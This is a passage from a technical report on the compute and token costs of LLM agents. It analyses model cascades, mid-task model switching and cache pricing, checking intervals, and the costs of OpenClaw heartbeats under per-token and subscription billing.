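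The cascade doubled the average time per task, from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. A 30-minute limit on the small model would reduce that to 65.5 minutes but would also reduce the saving. Sun and colleagues value waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, the extra 43 minutes would cost $24 if someone had to wait, far more than the price of the 0.9 GPU-hours the cascade saves per task. The cascade therefore suits jobs that run overnight or in the background. Changing the effort setting instead of the model can shorten the wait. With GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, starting at low effort cut the bill by only 4.8% compared with fixed extra-high effort, but cut the total cost, including waiting time, by 19.5%.

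## Changing models in the middle of a task

When a cascade passes a task to the large model, the small model's work goes to waste. An agent can avoid this by changing models during the run, giving easy turns to the small model and hard ones to the large model.

Changing models mid-task is attractive because steps differ widely in difficulty. *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) ran each step of a large set of agent tasks on four models, from GPT-4o down to Llama-3-8B. Only 14.2% of the steps needed GPT-4o, and Llama-3-8B came within 2% of GPT-4o's quality on 35.3%. In the paper's opening example, a seven-step document analysis costs $0.42 with a large model, and moving four steps to a small model at $0.03 each lowers the total to $0.18. But if all seven steps cost the same on the large model, the new total should be $0.30 (three steps at $0.06 and four at $0.03), a saving of 29% instead of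 57%.

When an agent switches models during a run, the new model has to process the whole context from scratch, because each model has its own cache. Any mistakes the new model makes also stay in the history that later turns build on.

### What a switch costs

Moving one turn to a cheaper model can make that turn's input more expensive, because the cheaper model has none of the context cached. Suppose the small model costs one fifth as much as the large one, and both charge 1.25 times their normal input price for a cache write and 0.1 times for a cache read. The large model can read each token of context from its cache for 0.1 times its normal input price. The small model has to write each token to its cache, which costs 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 times the large model's normal input price, or two and a half times as much as the large model's cache read.

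From its second turn on, the small model reads the context for 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 units per token. Over m turns, the move saves money on input when

0.25 + 0.02(m − 1) < 0.10m, or equivalently m > 2.875,

so the small model has to keep control for at least three turns. In general, if the small model's price is a fraction p of the large one's, and w and r are the write and read multipliers, the condition is m > p(w − r)/(r(1 − p)).

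Recent cuts in the price of cache reads have raised this threshold by making it cheaper to stay with the current model. The table uses prices from late November and early December 2026, expressed as multiples of the larger model's normal input price.

| Switch | Staying, per turn | First turn after the switch | Later turns | Turns needed to save money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 3 |
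| GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.0125 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.0125 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.025 | Never |

Opus 5.5 never makes up the cost of the switch on rereading alone, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for both models.

Switching to the small model for one turn saves money on input only if writing to its cache costs less than reading from the large model's cache (p < r/w). In the example, this requires the large model to cost more than 12.5 times as much as the small one, or more than 50 times as much at Fable 5.2's read multiplier.

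These thresholds leave out the saving on output. If output costs five times as much as fresh input on both models, each output token costs 5 units on the large model and 1 on the small one. A one-turn switch adds 0.15 units per token of context, so it saves money only if the output is longer than 3.75% of the context. Typical coding-agent calls produce far less output than that. vLLM (2026), which develops software for running models, reports a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444 in a public collection of real coding sessions. At those lengths, switching for one turn would add 21,300 units for input and save 1,776 on output.

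The thresholds also leave out the cost of returning to the large model. If its cache has survived, only the text added since the switch has to be written to it. The small model has already cached the same text, so the agent pays for those writes twice. If the large model's cache has expired, processing the earlier text costs 1.25 units per token instead of 0.10. Anthropic's standard cache lifetime is five minutes, so a 25-turn absence would stay within it only if the turns averaged less than 12 seconds.

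### Why studies disagree about switching

Paul and Nandy's AgentRouter is a small classifier that chooses one of four models for each step. It bases the choice on the type of task, the depth of reasoning, the tools and output format required, and how full the context is. On 2,400 tasks, it cut costs by 71.8% compared with using GPT-4o throughout and kept 97.3% of the quality. The saving fell to 58% on a type of agent software absent from the training data.

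Paul and Nandy list prices for output tokens only, and don't explain how they billed input or whether they counted caching. *TurnCost* (2026) criticises this omission in several routing studies. The omission matters less for these models, because OpenAI discounted GPT-4o's cached input by only 50%. If input prices had the same ratios as the listed output prices, uncached input would cost 16% of GPT-4o's normal price on GPT-4o-mini and about 1% on Llama-3-8B, both well below the 50% for cached input on GPT-4o. The percentage saved would still shrink, because caching would also lower the bill for using GPT-4o throughout. With a large model that discounts cached input by 95%, switching for one turn to a model at 16% of its price would lose money on input.

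The test's design probably raised the quality figure. When a finished task scored too low, the system reran the task's failed steps on GPT-4o, and in the test it used the correct answers to decide when a rerun was needed. An operator wouldn't have those answers, though reruns happened in fewer than 4% of tasks.

Lu, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Unified AI Gateway*, calculated how much rereading adds to the cost. Their example is a coding agent with a context of 80,000 tokens, 94.2% of which is available from the cache at 0.1 times the normal price. They assume that every switch forces the new model to reread the whole context. If the agent switches on 25% of the calls that could have used the cache, its input costs 2.39 times as much as it would without any cache loss. At 50% the factor is 3.79, and at 75% it is 5.18. If cached tokens instead cost 0.025 times the normal price, the factor is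 already 3.8 at 25%.

This calculation uses assumed switching rates. It also gives every model the same price, so it leaves out the main reason to switch. But even switching to a model at one fifth of the price would cost more on a single call, because a fresh read would cost 0.20 units per token and staying costs an average of 0.15. Lu and colleagues propose converting one model's cache into a form that another can use. So far, researchers have shown this only for selected pairs of models.

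Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-Step LLM Interaction*, measured how much time rereading adds on a single graphics processor. Their agent alternates between two versions of the same model, one of which stores its parameters less precisely and so generates text faster. The versions can share a cache, and the switches lengthened prefill by only 2.1–3.8%. The researchers calculated that the same switches between separate models would lengthen prefill by 7.5–18% if each model kept its own cache, and by 31–54% if the incoming model reread the whole context every time. However, the contexts averaged only about 2,000 tokens, and prefill took 5–19% of the model's running time, so even the worst case would lengthen a run by only about 10%.

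In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) found that frequent switching can still save money despite cache losses. Their router estimates how likely each of eight models is to make the right tool calls, and chooses the cheapest one that is likely enough to do so. They replayed recorded conversations under three policies, with a separate cache for each model.

| Policy | Cost per request | Correct answers |
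|---|---|---|
| Choose anew for every request | $0.0041 | 73.6% |
| Keep the current model while it is likely to be right | $0.0044 | 74.0% |
| Choose once, at the start | $0.0033 | 67.9% |

Keeping the current model cost 7% more than choosing again. Choosing once was the cheapest policy per correct answer, at 0.48 cents compared with 0.55 cents for choosing again. Each extra correct answer from choosing again cost about 1.4 cents, which is a small amount if a wrong tool call could place the wrong order or delete a file.

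Large price differences help explain why switching won. GPT-5.4 cost 50 times as much per input token as GPT-5-nano, so an uncached read on GPT-5-nano, at $0.05 per million tokens, cost a fifth as much as a cached read on GPT-5.4. Inputs were also short, averaging about 3,000 tokens for most models.

The router also switched less often than "every turn" suggests, because Agarwal and colleagues use "turn" for a user's request, which can take many model calls. In the simulated tasks from one benchmark, most models made a median of 21 calls per request, and these tasks accounted for 69% of the router's spending in the main test. The chosen model therefore often stayed in use well beyond the three-turn threshold. The replayed sequences were also short, because the researchers put a tenth of all requests in the test set and replayed only consecutive ones. If the split was random, about nine in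 ten sequences contained just two requests. These results can't show whether choosing again before every model call is worthwhile during a long agent run.

| Study | Context | Largest price gap | Caches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Not given | 83-fold (output) | Not mentioned | Switching saved 71.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 3,000 tokens | 50-fold (input) | One per model | Choosing anew beat keeping the current model |
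| Li and colleagues | About 2,000 tokens | Two versions of one model | Shared, separate or lost | 2–54% more prefill time |
| Lu and colleagues | 80,000 tokens | None | Lost at every switch | Input cost 2.4–5.2 times as much |

The results are consistent given these conditions. Frequent switching works when contexts are short and price gaps are very large, and an agent that goes back and forth also needs each model's cache to last until it returns to that model. A coding agent with 142,000 tokens of context and a small model at a quarter of the price should switch rarely.

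Some newer routers account for the cache when choosing a model. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) counts the whole history at the normal input price after a switch. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a router that estimates how much of the prompt each model still has cached, even if the agent last used that model several turns earlier. vLLM's *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* (2026) counts the lost cache against switching and blocks switches in the middle of a tool loop. In a test of 21,600 turns, this reduced switches by 79%.

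### Running a cascade on every turn

An agent can also run a cascade on each turn, in which the small model proposes an action and the large model handles the turn if a check rejects that action. In *Brick*, Massa and Cristofanilli (2026) object that a cascade starts every turn with the cheapest model, even if that model failed on the previous one.

In the paper's test on 5,504 separate questions, a cascade like FrugalGPT cost $0.002800 per question counting only the accepted answers, and $0.004114 including the rejected ones. The second figure is 1.47 times the first, although the paper also gives the ratio as 1.66. Rejected attempts would add to an agent's costs on every turn, so the extra cost would grow with the length of the run, but the ratio would stay the same.

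Massa and Cristofanilli go too far in calling cascades "structurally wasteful" for agents. In their test, the cascade cost 87% less than using the most expensive model for everything, even counting rejected answers. In Paul and Nandy's test, which did involve agents, using a cascade on every step saved 44.1% and kept 96.8% of the quality. Calling the small model on every turn also keeps its cache available, which avoids the full reread that makes occasional switches expensive. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because an agent that accepts a wrong action has to continue from its consequences. The cascade answered 69.4% of Massa and Cristofanilli's questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for the most expensive model.

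### Mistakes that stay in the history

Li and colleagues measured how often a weaker model's action ruins a task. They used ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household tasks, and compared a model at full precision with a version that stores each parameter in 3 bits instead of 16. Given the same context, the two versions chose different actions on 15% of steps. They then continued the task from both actions. In 7% of these cases, or about 1% of all steps, the full-precision action led to success and the 3-bit action to failure.

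The average task took 22 steps, so there was about one critical step in every four tasks. When the 3-bit version wrote every response, the success rate fell from 87.2% to 75.5%. A router trained to recognise critical steps raised it to 86.9%, with the 3-bit version writing 78% of the tokens. Assigning steps at random in about the same proportions gave 78.8%. A separate small model would probably make more critical errors than a compressed copy of the large one.

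Critical steps don't always come at the same point in a task. On ALFWorld, two thirds were in the first two steps, so using the stronger version at the start and the weaker one afterwards worked nearly as well as the router. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, more than half were in steps four to nine. The router succeeded on 68.2% of those tasks, while the best fixed schedule succeeded on 63.5%.

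Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure this cost in their replay, because they scored each request with the correct history before it. A cheap model's mistake could lower that request's score but couldn't affect the next request.

### Why recorded runs mislead

Testing a router by replaying recorded runs takes little compute. But after a switch, the new model may take a different action and get a different result, and then the rest of the recording no longer applies. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, August 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

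Gonuguntla tested two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified in about 900 runs. He stopped each run after 30% and 70% of its steps, rebuilt the working environment and continued from there with two copies. One copy switched to the other model, while a control copy kept the same one to show how much runs differ by chance. The table gives the share of the original run's remaining steps that the new run matched before it first took a different action.

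| Switch | Point of switch | Control, same model | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small to large | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large to small | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large to small | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

By another measure, switching changed 61–94% of the later actions. When the small model started the run, much of this change was due to chance, since 49–67% of the actions also changed in its control runs. The evidence is clearest for early switches from large to small, where 90% of the actions changed, compared with 23% in the controls.

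Gonuguntla also used the recordings to predict whether each switched run would fix its bug. The predictions were wrong for all three runs that succeeded and for two that failed. Predicting failure every time would have been right for those two.

The evidence that switching models changes outcomes is weak. Five switched runs had a different outcome from the original run and none of the 359 controls did, but those five involved only three bugs. Both models were small and compressed, and they solved 0–3% of the tasks. The evidence that switching changes the agent's actions is much stronger, and it is enough to show that replay is unsafe for testing a switch partway through a run. Zhou and colleagues' simulated cascade doesn't have this problem, because its large model starts each task from scratch, so its recorded runs remain valid.

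### Handing over once

Another approach is to start with the small model and switch to the large one for all later decisions if the small one has trouble. This requires at most one full reread.

Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, developed a method for choosing when to switch from a small model to a large one. The scaffold adds up warning signs such as repeated actions, invalid actions and low confidence. It switches when the total suggests that the large model could rescue the task. To train the method, they ran both models on each task from the start. If only the large model succeeded, a third model read the small model's run and marked the range of steps where a switch looked useful.

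The paper compares this adaptive handover with other policies on 274 ALFWorld tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B as the small model and Qwen3.6-27B as the large one. It measures compute use as the average number of calls per task, weighted by model size.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48 | 99 |
| Large model for single uncertain steps | 110 | 177 |
| Decide after four actions whether to restart with the large model | 115 | 190 |
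| Hand over after 16 actions | 137 | 181 |
| Adaptive handover | 159 | 183 |
| Large model only | 163 | 208 |

The adaptive handover cost 12% less than the large model alone and solved four fewer tasks. It solved 113 tasks that the small model would have failed and missed two that the small model would have solved. Its lead over the fixed handover is less certain because some of the original records lacked the confidence measure. In a rerun with complete data, the adaptive policy solved 153 tasks and the fixed policy 141, but the adaptive policy cost 8% more.

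Counting calls leaves out the compute the new model uses to reread the history after a handover. By call count, Lei and Huang's adaptive handover used 4% less compute than the restart policy. When they weighted tokens by model size instead, it used 2.5% more, although it still solved 44 more tasks. The scaffold passed on at most 4,000 characters of history, so a handover in a long coding session would involve far more rereading.

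The timing of the handover mattered less than one might expect from the training method. Lei and Huang tried handing over three actions before the marked step, at the step itself and three actions after it, on 75 tasks that only the large model had solved from the start. The large model solved 56 tasks from the earliest point, 52 from the marked step and 47 from the latest point.

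## How often the agent calls the model

The model determines the price of each call. An operator can also reduce the number of calls, either by getting the agent to finish a task in fewer turns or by waking it less often when it has nothing to do.

### Turns and long tool outputs

Many cost-cutting methods shorten what tools return, on the theory that long build logs and file listings fill the context. *TurnCost* (October 2026) tested this by repricing 600 public recordings of coding agents. The recordings cover two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. The study rebuilt the context of every turn, worked out which part a near-perfect cache would have held, and priced that part at a tenth of the price of fresh input.

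Long tool outputs were rare. The median output had 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the scaffold and model, and outputs the size of a large build log made up about 1% of the total. The runs were long, with medians of 60 to 134 turns. More than half of all tool-output tokens came from edits, because the editing tool returns the changed part of the file, which the agent probably needs.

The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), and average output length explained 4%. The 10% of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the 10% with the fewest, and cost seven times as much even though their tool outputs were half as long. In Smékal's experiment, too, turns and cost were strongly correlated (0.95).

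Output length matters more than the contrast between 84% and 4% suggests. Cost is a sum over turns, so some of the relationship between turns and cost is arithmetic, as the study acknowledges. Runs with more turns also happened to have shorter outputs, which hides part of the effect of length. Output length explains about two thirds of the variation in cost that remains after accounting for the number of turns. A factor that varies little between runs can also make up a large part of each run's cost. Tool outputs made up 66–74% of the text added to the context, and a free and perfect compressor that shrank each of them to 5% of its length would have cut costs by 48–60%.

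Practical methods save much less. One is to have a cheap model summarise a long output and put only the summary in the main context. Unlike switching models, this leaves the main model's cache intact. It saves money only if the number of remaining turns exceeds the cheap model's fresh input price divided by the main model's cached input price. The threshold is somewhat higher when the cost of the summary itself is included. In the study's example, the prices are $0.15 and $0.30, so one more turn is enough. At the November prices above, GPT-6.2 Sol summarising for GPT-6.2 Astra needs at least five more turns, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 summarising for Claude Fable 5.2 needs at least ten.

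When the scaffold delegated nearly every output to a cheap model, the simulated savings were 11–19%. Cutting the text off instead saved almost the same amount, with a difference of at most 0.17 percentage points across 20 comparisons. The abstract reports that delegation raised costs in half the settings, but the increase can have been at most 0.17% of the bill, because delegation saved nearly as much as cutting text off, which needs no model call and so can't cost more than leaving the text alone. The choice should depend on which method leaves the agent better informed, which the study didn't measure. It did find that after a cut, the agent's next action narrowed the request 77% of the time if the scaffold suggested how to do so, compared with 44% if the scaffold only said that text had been cut.

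The recordings leave out every run that hit its turn limit, so they exclude the worst cases of an agent repeating steps without making progress. They also can't show whether an agent could take fewer turns without failing more often.

Skipping unnecessary turns saves more than batching necessary ones. The 50-turn run in the first section costs about $3.22 on GPT-6.2 Astra, including cache writes. If half of its turns were unnecessary and the agent skipped them, the run would cost $1.40, or 57% less. If all the work was necessary but the agent requested two files at a time, the run would take 25 turns that each add 4,000 tokens, and it would cost $2.60, or 19% less. Both changes reduce how often the model rereads earlier text, but skipping turns also avoids the text they would have added.

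### What each call has to contain

In most agents, every call includes the whole history, whether or not the step needs it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the alternatives mathematically. Its Language Model Agent Machine is an idealised agent in which the model's ability is fixed and only the scaffold's choices vary. The context holds a limited number of results, a separate store holds more, and the analysis counts every call and every transfer between the two. The scaffold may copy and move results, but only the model or a tool can produce a new one, because otherwise the scaffold could do the task itself without that work being counted.

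Suppose a task has n steps and each needs only the result of the one before. The total input grows in proportion to n if the scaffold sends the model only that result at each step, and in proportion to n² if it sends the whole history. The researchers tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem.

| Method | Input tokens per chain | Final answer correct | Every step correct |
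|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems in one call | 1,311 | 65 | 64 |
| One problem per call, full history | 35,124 | 67 | 65 |
| One problem per call, only what it needs, with a check | 3,217 | 70 | 70 |

Sending only what was needed cut the input by a factor of 11, but caching would remove much of that advantage. On a separate set of maths chains, an elevenfold gap in tokens became a threefold gap in cost with caching. On an artificial chain of 64 steps, the gap shrank from a factor of 7.1 to 1.7. Choosing what to send also requires knowing in advance what each step needs. This is easy in a chain of maths problems, but when an agent is looking for a bug, it may not become clear until turn 30 that a file from turn 4 mattered.

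Putting the whole task into one call used the least input but solved the fewest chains, 65, compared with 67 for working step by step with the full history and 70 for the checked method. The evidence that the single call is less reliable is weak. It failed on five chains that the checked method solved, but a difference that one-sided would occur about one time in 16 even if the two methods were equally good. Since working step by step solved only two more chains than the single call, the improvement to 70 probably came more from the checks than from splitting up the task. For work that a strong model can do in one go, a single call followed by a good check may well use the least compute.

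Zhao and colleagues also calculate when storing results is worthwhile. In their example, an agent produces n results and then needs all of them again in a scrambled order. If the context and the store together have room for every result, the number of calls grows in proportion to n. If they have room for only m results, the number grows roughly with n²/m, because the model has to redo earlier steps to recover lost results. With 1,000 results and room for 100, n²/m is 10,000. The proof fixes the number of calls only to within a large constant factor, and the scrambled order is deliberately difficult, since most tasks reuse recent results more than old ones. But saving a file to disk uses few resources, so an agent should save any result it might need again before the scaffold summarises or deletes the history.

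### How often to check the work

Checks add calls, but they can lower the total by catching a mistake before the agent builds on it. Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with probability ε, and a mistake makes all later steps useless. The agent checks its work every k steps, and a check uses as much compute as c model calls. If the check finds a mistake, the agent returns to the last point that passed a check and repeats those k steps.

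A stretch of k steps comes out right with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + c, and there are n/k stretches, which gives an expected total of

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k model calls.

Frequent checks waste money on checking, and rare checks waste it on repeated work. The cheapest interval is

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε).

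When errors are rare and checks take little compute, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/ε), where c is the compute per check and ε is the error rate. A check that takes four times as much compute should therefore happen about half as often.

The table applies the formula to a 16-step task with an error rate of 4.9% per step, the rate Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra on their test problem. Each entry is the expected number of model calls.

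| Cost of a check | Every step | Every 2 steps | Every 4 steps | Every 8 steps | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 34 | 27 | 24 | 27 | 38 |
| 4 calls | 84 | 53 | 39 | 36 | 45 |
| 16 calls | 286 | 159 | 98 | 72 | 71 |

If each check takes four calls, the best interval between checks, k*, is 7.1 steps. An agent that never checks makes 16 calls but finishes correctly 45% of the time. Compute use changes slowly near the best interval, so a rough estimate is good enough. With the one-call check, any interval from two to eight steps keeps compute use within about 10% of the minimum.

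The test problem was a chain of multiplications and additions on 16-digit numbers. The formula predicted that 44.8% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. It also correctly predicted the cheapest checking interval at all three prices, though the match at the highest price is partly luck, because the formula puts checking every eight steps and checking only at the end within 1% of each other there. A second test ran each policy on 100 new chains. The policy selected by a rule fixed in advance was to check every four steps, and it used the fewest calls of any policy that met the target of 90% success. It failed once and used an average of 25.2 calls, exactly as forecast.

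Both tests used ordinary code for the checks. In the second, the code combined the arithmetic of several steps into one formula, which is rarely possible for an agent's real work. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but measured error rates differed sharply from one point in a chain to another. If the cost of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, as it might be for a reviewer who reads everything, the best interval is one step. The agent can also go back only if it can undo its actions. It can restore a file but can't unsend an email, so it should check before any irreversible step, whatever interval the formula gives.

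Even an imperfect check after each step can make a task more likely to succeed. Suppose the check accepts 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. By the paper's formulas, the chance that an accepted step is wrong falls from 4.9% to 0.5%, and the 16-step task succeeds 92% of the time. The task takes 33 calls, based on the 0.874 calls per check that the researchers measured. Requiring a second check raises the success rate to 99% and the number of calls to 51. This assumes that the two checks err independently, but two calls to the same model might produce the same mistake.

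### Heartbeats

Some agents also call the model when nobody has asked for anything. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Its heartbeat is a scheduled model call that checks whether the idle agent has anything to do.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the agent's scheduled model calls, or heartbeats, worked in autumn 2026. By default, a background program scheduled one every 30 minutes, or every hour if the user had logged in through an Anthropic account. The program skipped the call outside the hours the user had set, while the agent was busy, or when the agent's checklist existed but was empty.

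If nothing rules out the call, the program sends a fixed prompt to the agent's main conversation as though the user had typed it. The prompt tells the model to follow the checklist, ignore tasks from earlier chats, and answer NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. By default, the context includes the whole conversation so far, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the agent's workspace files. The model can use its tools, as on any other turn.

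If the answer is NO_REPLY, the scaffold discards it and nothing appears in the chat. The scaffold sends any other answer to the user as a message. A silent heartbeat costs nearly as much as one that finds something, because almost all of the cost is for input.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. Its *Heartbeat migration* explains that scheduled checks are now ordinary jobs that the user can edit or delete. But setup still creates one called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, so the costs below also apply to it.

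### A night that cost $18.75

In February 2026, Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* reported that about 25 heartbeats had cost one user $18.75 overnight. Each sent 120,000 tokens to a Claude Opus model, at a cost of about $0.75, in effect to check whether it was daytime yet. The report is based on a post on X, apparently by Benjamin De Kraker, whom the article cites for a related figure.

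The details fit the software of the time. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (January 2026) gives a default prompt that tells the agent to consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check on its human during the day. To follow that instruction at night, an agent has to work out the time and wait. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* also mentions people losing $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat, possibly referring to the same case.

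Each heartbeat cost $0.75 for 120,000 tokens, or $6.25 per million. Hygaard's *Saving 52% on Claude API Costs with Cache Optimization*, an account by another OpenClaw user, gives the same rate for writing to Claude Opus 4.6's five-minute cache ($1.03 for 165,000 tokens). That is 1.25 times the model's fresh input price of $5 per million. Each heartbeat was therefore charged for storing the whole conversation in a cache that expired 25 minutes before the next heartbeat. Without caching, the night would have cost $15.00.

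Twenty-five calls at half-hour intervals would span 12 hours, which is long for one night, so the agent may have called the model more than once on some heartbeats. Notebookcheck's estimate of about $250 a week assumes 48 such calls a day, at a daily cost of $36.

A busy agent costs far more than that. PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* describes Peter Steinberger's bill for about 100 Codex agents, which made 7.6 million requests. On average, each agent cost $435 a day and made a request every 34 seconds. Heartbeats matter mainly for personal agents that are idle most of the day, where they can easily be the largest part of the bill.

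### The interval and the cache

Calling the model every four minutes can cost less than calling it every half hour, because each call renews Anthropic's five-minute cache. Reading the context from the cache costs 0.1 times the price of fresh input, so seven and a half reads per half hour cost 0.75 times the fresh price. With half-hourly calls, the cache expires between calls, and each call has to write the context again at 1.25 times the fresh price. The table extends this comparison to other schedules and to the lower read prices of newer models. Its figures are costs per half hour, as multiples of the context's fresh price, and exclude the first write and the model's output.

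| Schedule | Cache lifetime | Read at 0.1 | Read at 0.05 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Read at 0.025 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Every 30 minutes | No caching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Every 30 minutes | 1 hour | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Every 55 minutes | 1 hour | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

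An agent doesn't need to run a check every four minutes, and the one-hour cache is much cheaper anyway. Anthropic charges twice the uncached input price for a one-hour write, so the reported night would have cost $1.20 for the first call and $0.06 for each of the other 24, or $2.64 in total. But OpenClaw uses the five-minute cache by default with Anthropic's own service, so the user still pays for a cache write at every half-hourly check in the main conversation.

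OpenAI's minimum cache lifetime is 30 minutes, so the cache may expire just before the next call if an agent runs every half hour. An interval of 25 minutes is safer. The more expensive 12-hour option, which cache reads don't extend, suits agents that call the model only every few hours.

Hygaard measured the 3,451 gaps between messages in 30 days of ordinary chat with an OpenClaw agent. About 75% were shorter than five minutes, 21% were between five minutes and an hour, and 5% were longer. At a constant context of 165,000 tokens, the five-minute cache would have cost $1,111 and the one-hour cache $534. These costs were calculated from the timestamps, not taken from bills, and exclude the cost of output.

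A heartbeat can also keep the cache warm for the user's next message. Hygaard set one to run every 55 minutes on the same model as the conversation, at $0.08 a run, or about $2 a day. Rewriting the cache after a gap of over an hour had cost $1.65 each time, and there were 159 such gaps. Reading from a warm cache instead saves about $250 a month, while the heartbeats cost about $64.

In general, keeping the cache warm through a pause saves money if it takes fewer than (w − r)/r heartbeats, where w and r are the write and read multipliers. For the one-hour cache with a read multiplier of 0.1, the limit is 19 heartbeats, or about 17 hours at 55-minute intervals. On Claude Opus 5.5, the limit is about a day and a half. If a user goes away for a week, letting the cache expire is cheaper.

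### Cheaper ways to wait

OpenClaw's advice on reducing the cost of heartbeats includes using a cheaper model and a smaller context. Using a cheaper model can cost more overall, because its calls don't renew the main model's cache. Hygaard had been running heartbeats on Claude Sonnet, which kept Sonnet's cache warm while the conversation's Opus cache expired. At current prices, reading a long context from the cache costs $0.10 less per million tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Opus 5.5, but a one-hour cache write on Opus costs $7.80 more per million than a read. A single return to an expired cache therefore cancels the savings from 78 heartbeats, or 39 hours of half-hourly ones. According to OpenClaw, a heartbeat in the main conversation can also leave the cheaper model selected for the user's next turn, which may fail if the conversation is too long for that model.

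A smaller context avoids most of the cost. OpenClaw can run each heartbeat in a fresh session without the conversation history, which by its estimate cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At February's prices, 5,000 fresh tokens cost 2.5 cents, compared with 75 cents for the reported calls. Caching has since narrowed the difference. On Claude Opus 5.5, 5,000 fresh tokens cost 2.0 cents, and reading 120,000 tokens from a warm cache costs 2.4 cents. For 0.4 cents more, a heartbeat in the main conversation can use everything the user has said and also keeps the cache warm. A fresh session is better when the check doesn't depend on the conversation, and it can use a cheap model without any loss. Hermes Agent, which is also open source, offers both options. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends a heartbeat for watching something discussed in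 the current conversation, while Hermes Agent's scheduled jobs start a new session each time.

Restricting heartbeats to waking hours is another common suggestion, and whether it saves money also depends on the cache. A pause from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. skips 20 half-hourly calls. If each call would have paid for a five-minute cache write, the pause saves 25 times the uncached price of the context. If the calls would have read from a warm one-hour cache on Opus 5.5, it saves only 1.0 times that price, and the first call in the morning must rewrite the cache at 2.0 times that price.

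An agent can often wait for an event instead of polling. In OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, one kind of job runs when a particular command finishes. Another keeps an ordinary program running, such as one that follows a log file, and calls the model only when a line matches a pattern such as "ERROR". The agent uses no tokens while it waits, and it reacts within seconds or minutes instead of up to half an hour later. Where only a model can judge whether something needs attention, the agent can choose when to check next, within limits the user sets, checking often while a job is running and rarely afterwards.

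Event triggers are cheaper than polling only if events are rare. Handling one event in a fresh session of 5,000 tokens costs roughly the same as one cached heartbeat, so on Opus 5.5 half-hourly polling becomes cheaper above about 48 events a day. Notebookcheck reports that users who let their agents read every new post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, paid $8 per half hour, or more than $380 a day. OpenClaw groups lines that arrive close together and leaves at least 30 seconds between triggers, but that still allows up to 2,880 calls a day, so a busy source also needs a stricter filter and a spending cap.

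Heartbeats can be worth their cost if the agent does something useful when it wakes. As with the cost per solved task, the total has to include the calls where the agent found nothing to do. If heartbeats cost $36 a day and the agent sends one useful reminder a day, each reminder costs $36.

### Agents on flat subscriptions

Until April 2026, many OpenClaw users ran the agent on a Claude subscription for a fixed monthly fee instead of paying per token. The cheapest of these subscriptions cost $20 a month, while the reported heartbeats would cost $1,080 a month at Anthropic's per-token prices.

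That month Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside agent tools, Axios reported in *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw, but they had to pay per token or buy "extra usage" on top of their plan. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its per-token service. Demand was already straining Anthropic's capacity, and the company had limited how much subscribers could use in each five-hour session at peak times. A flat fee works when most people use far less than their limit, but an agent that runs day and night uses much more of it.

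In May, Anthropic announced a compromise in which subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for such agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Usage would be charged against the credit at per-token prices, and any unused credit would be lost. Anthropic paused this plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that use of its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), its command for running Claude Code from a script, and third-party apps still counts toward the subscription's ordinary limits.

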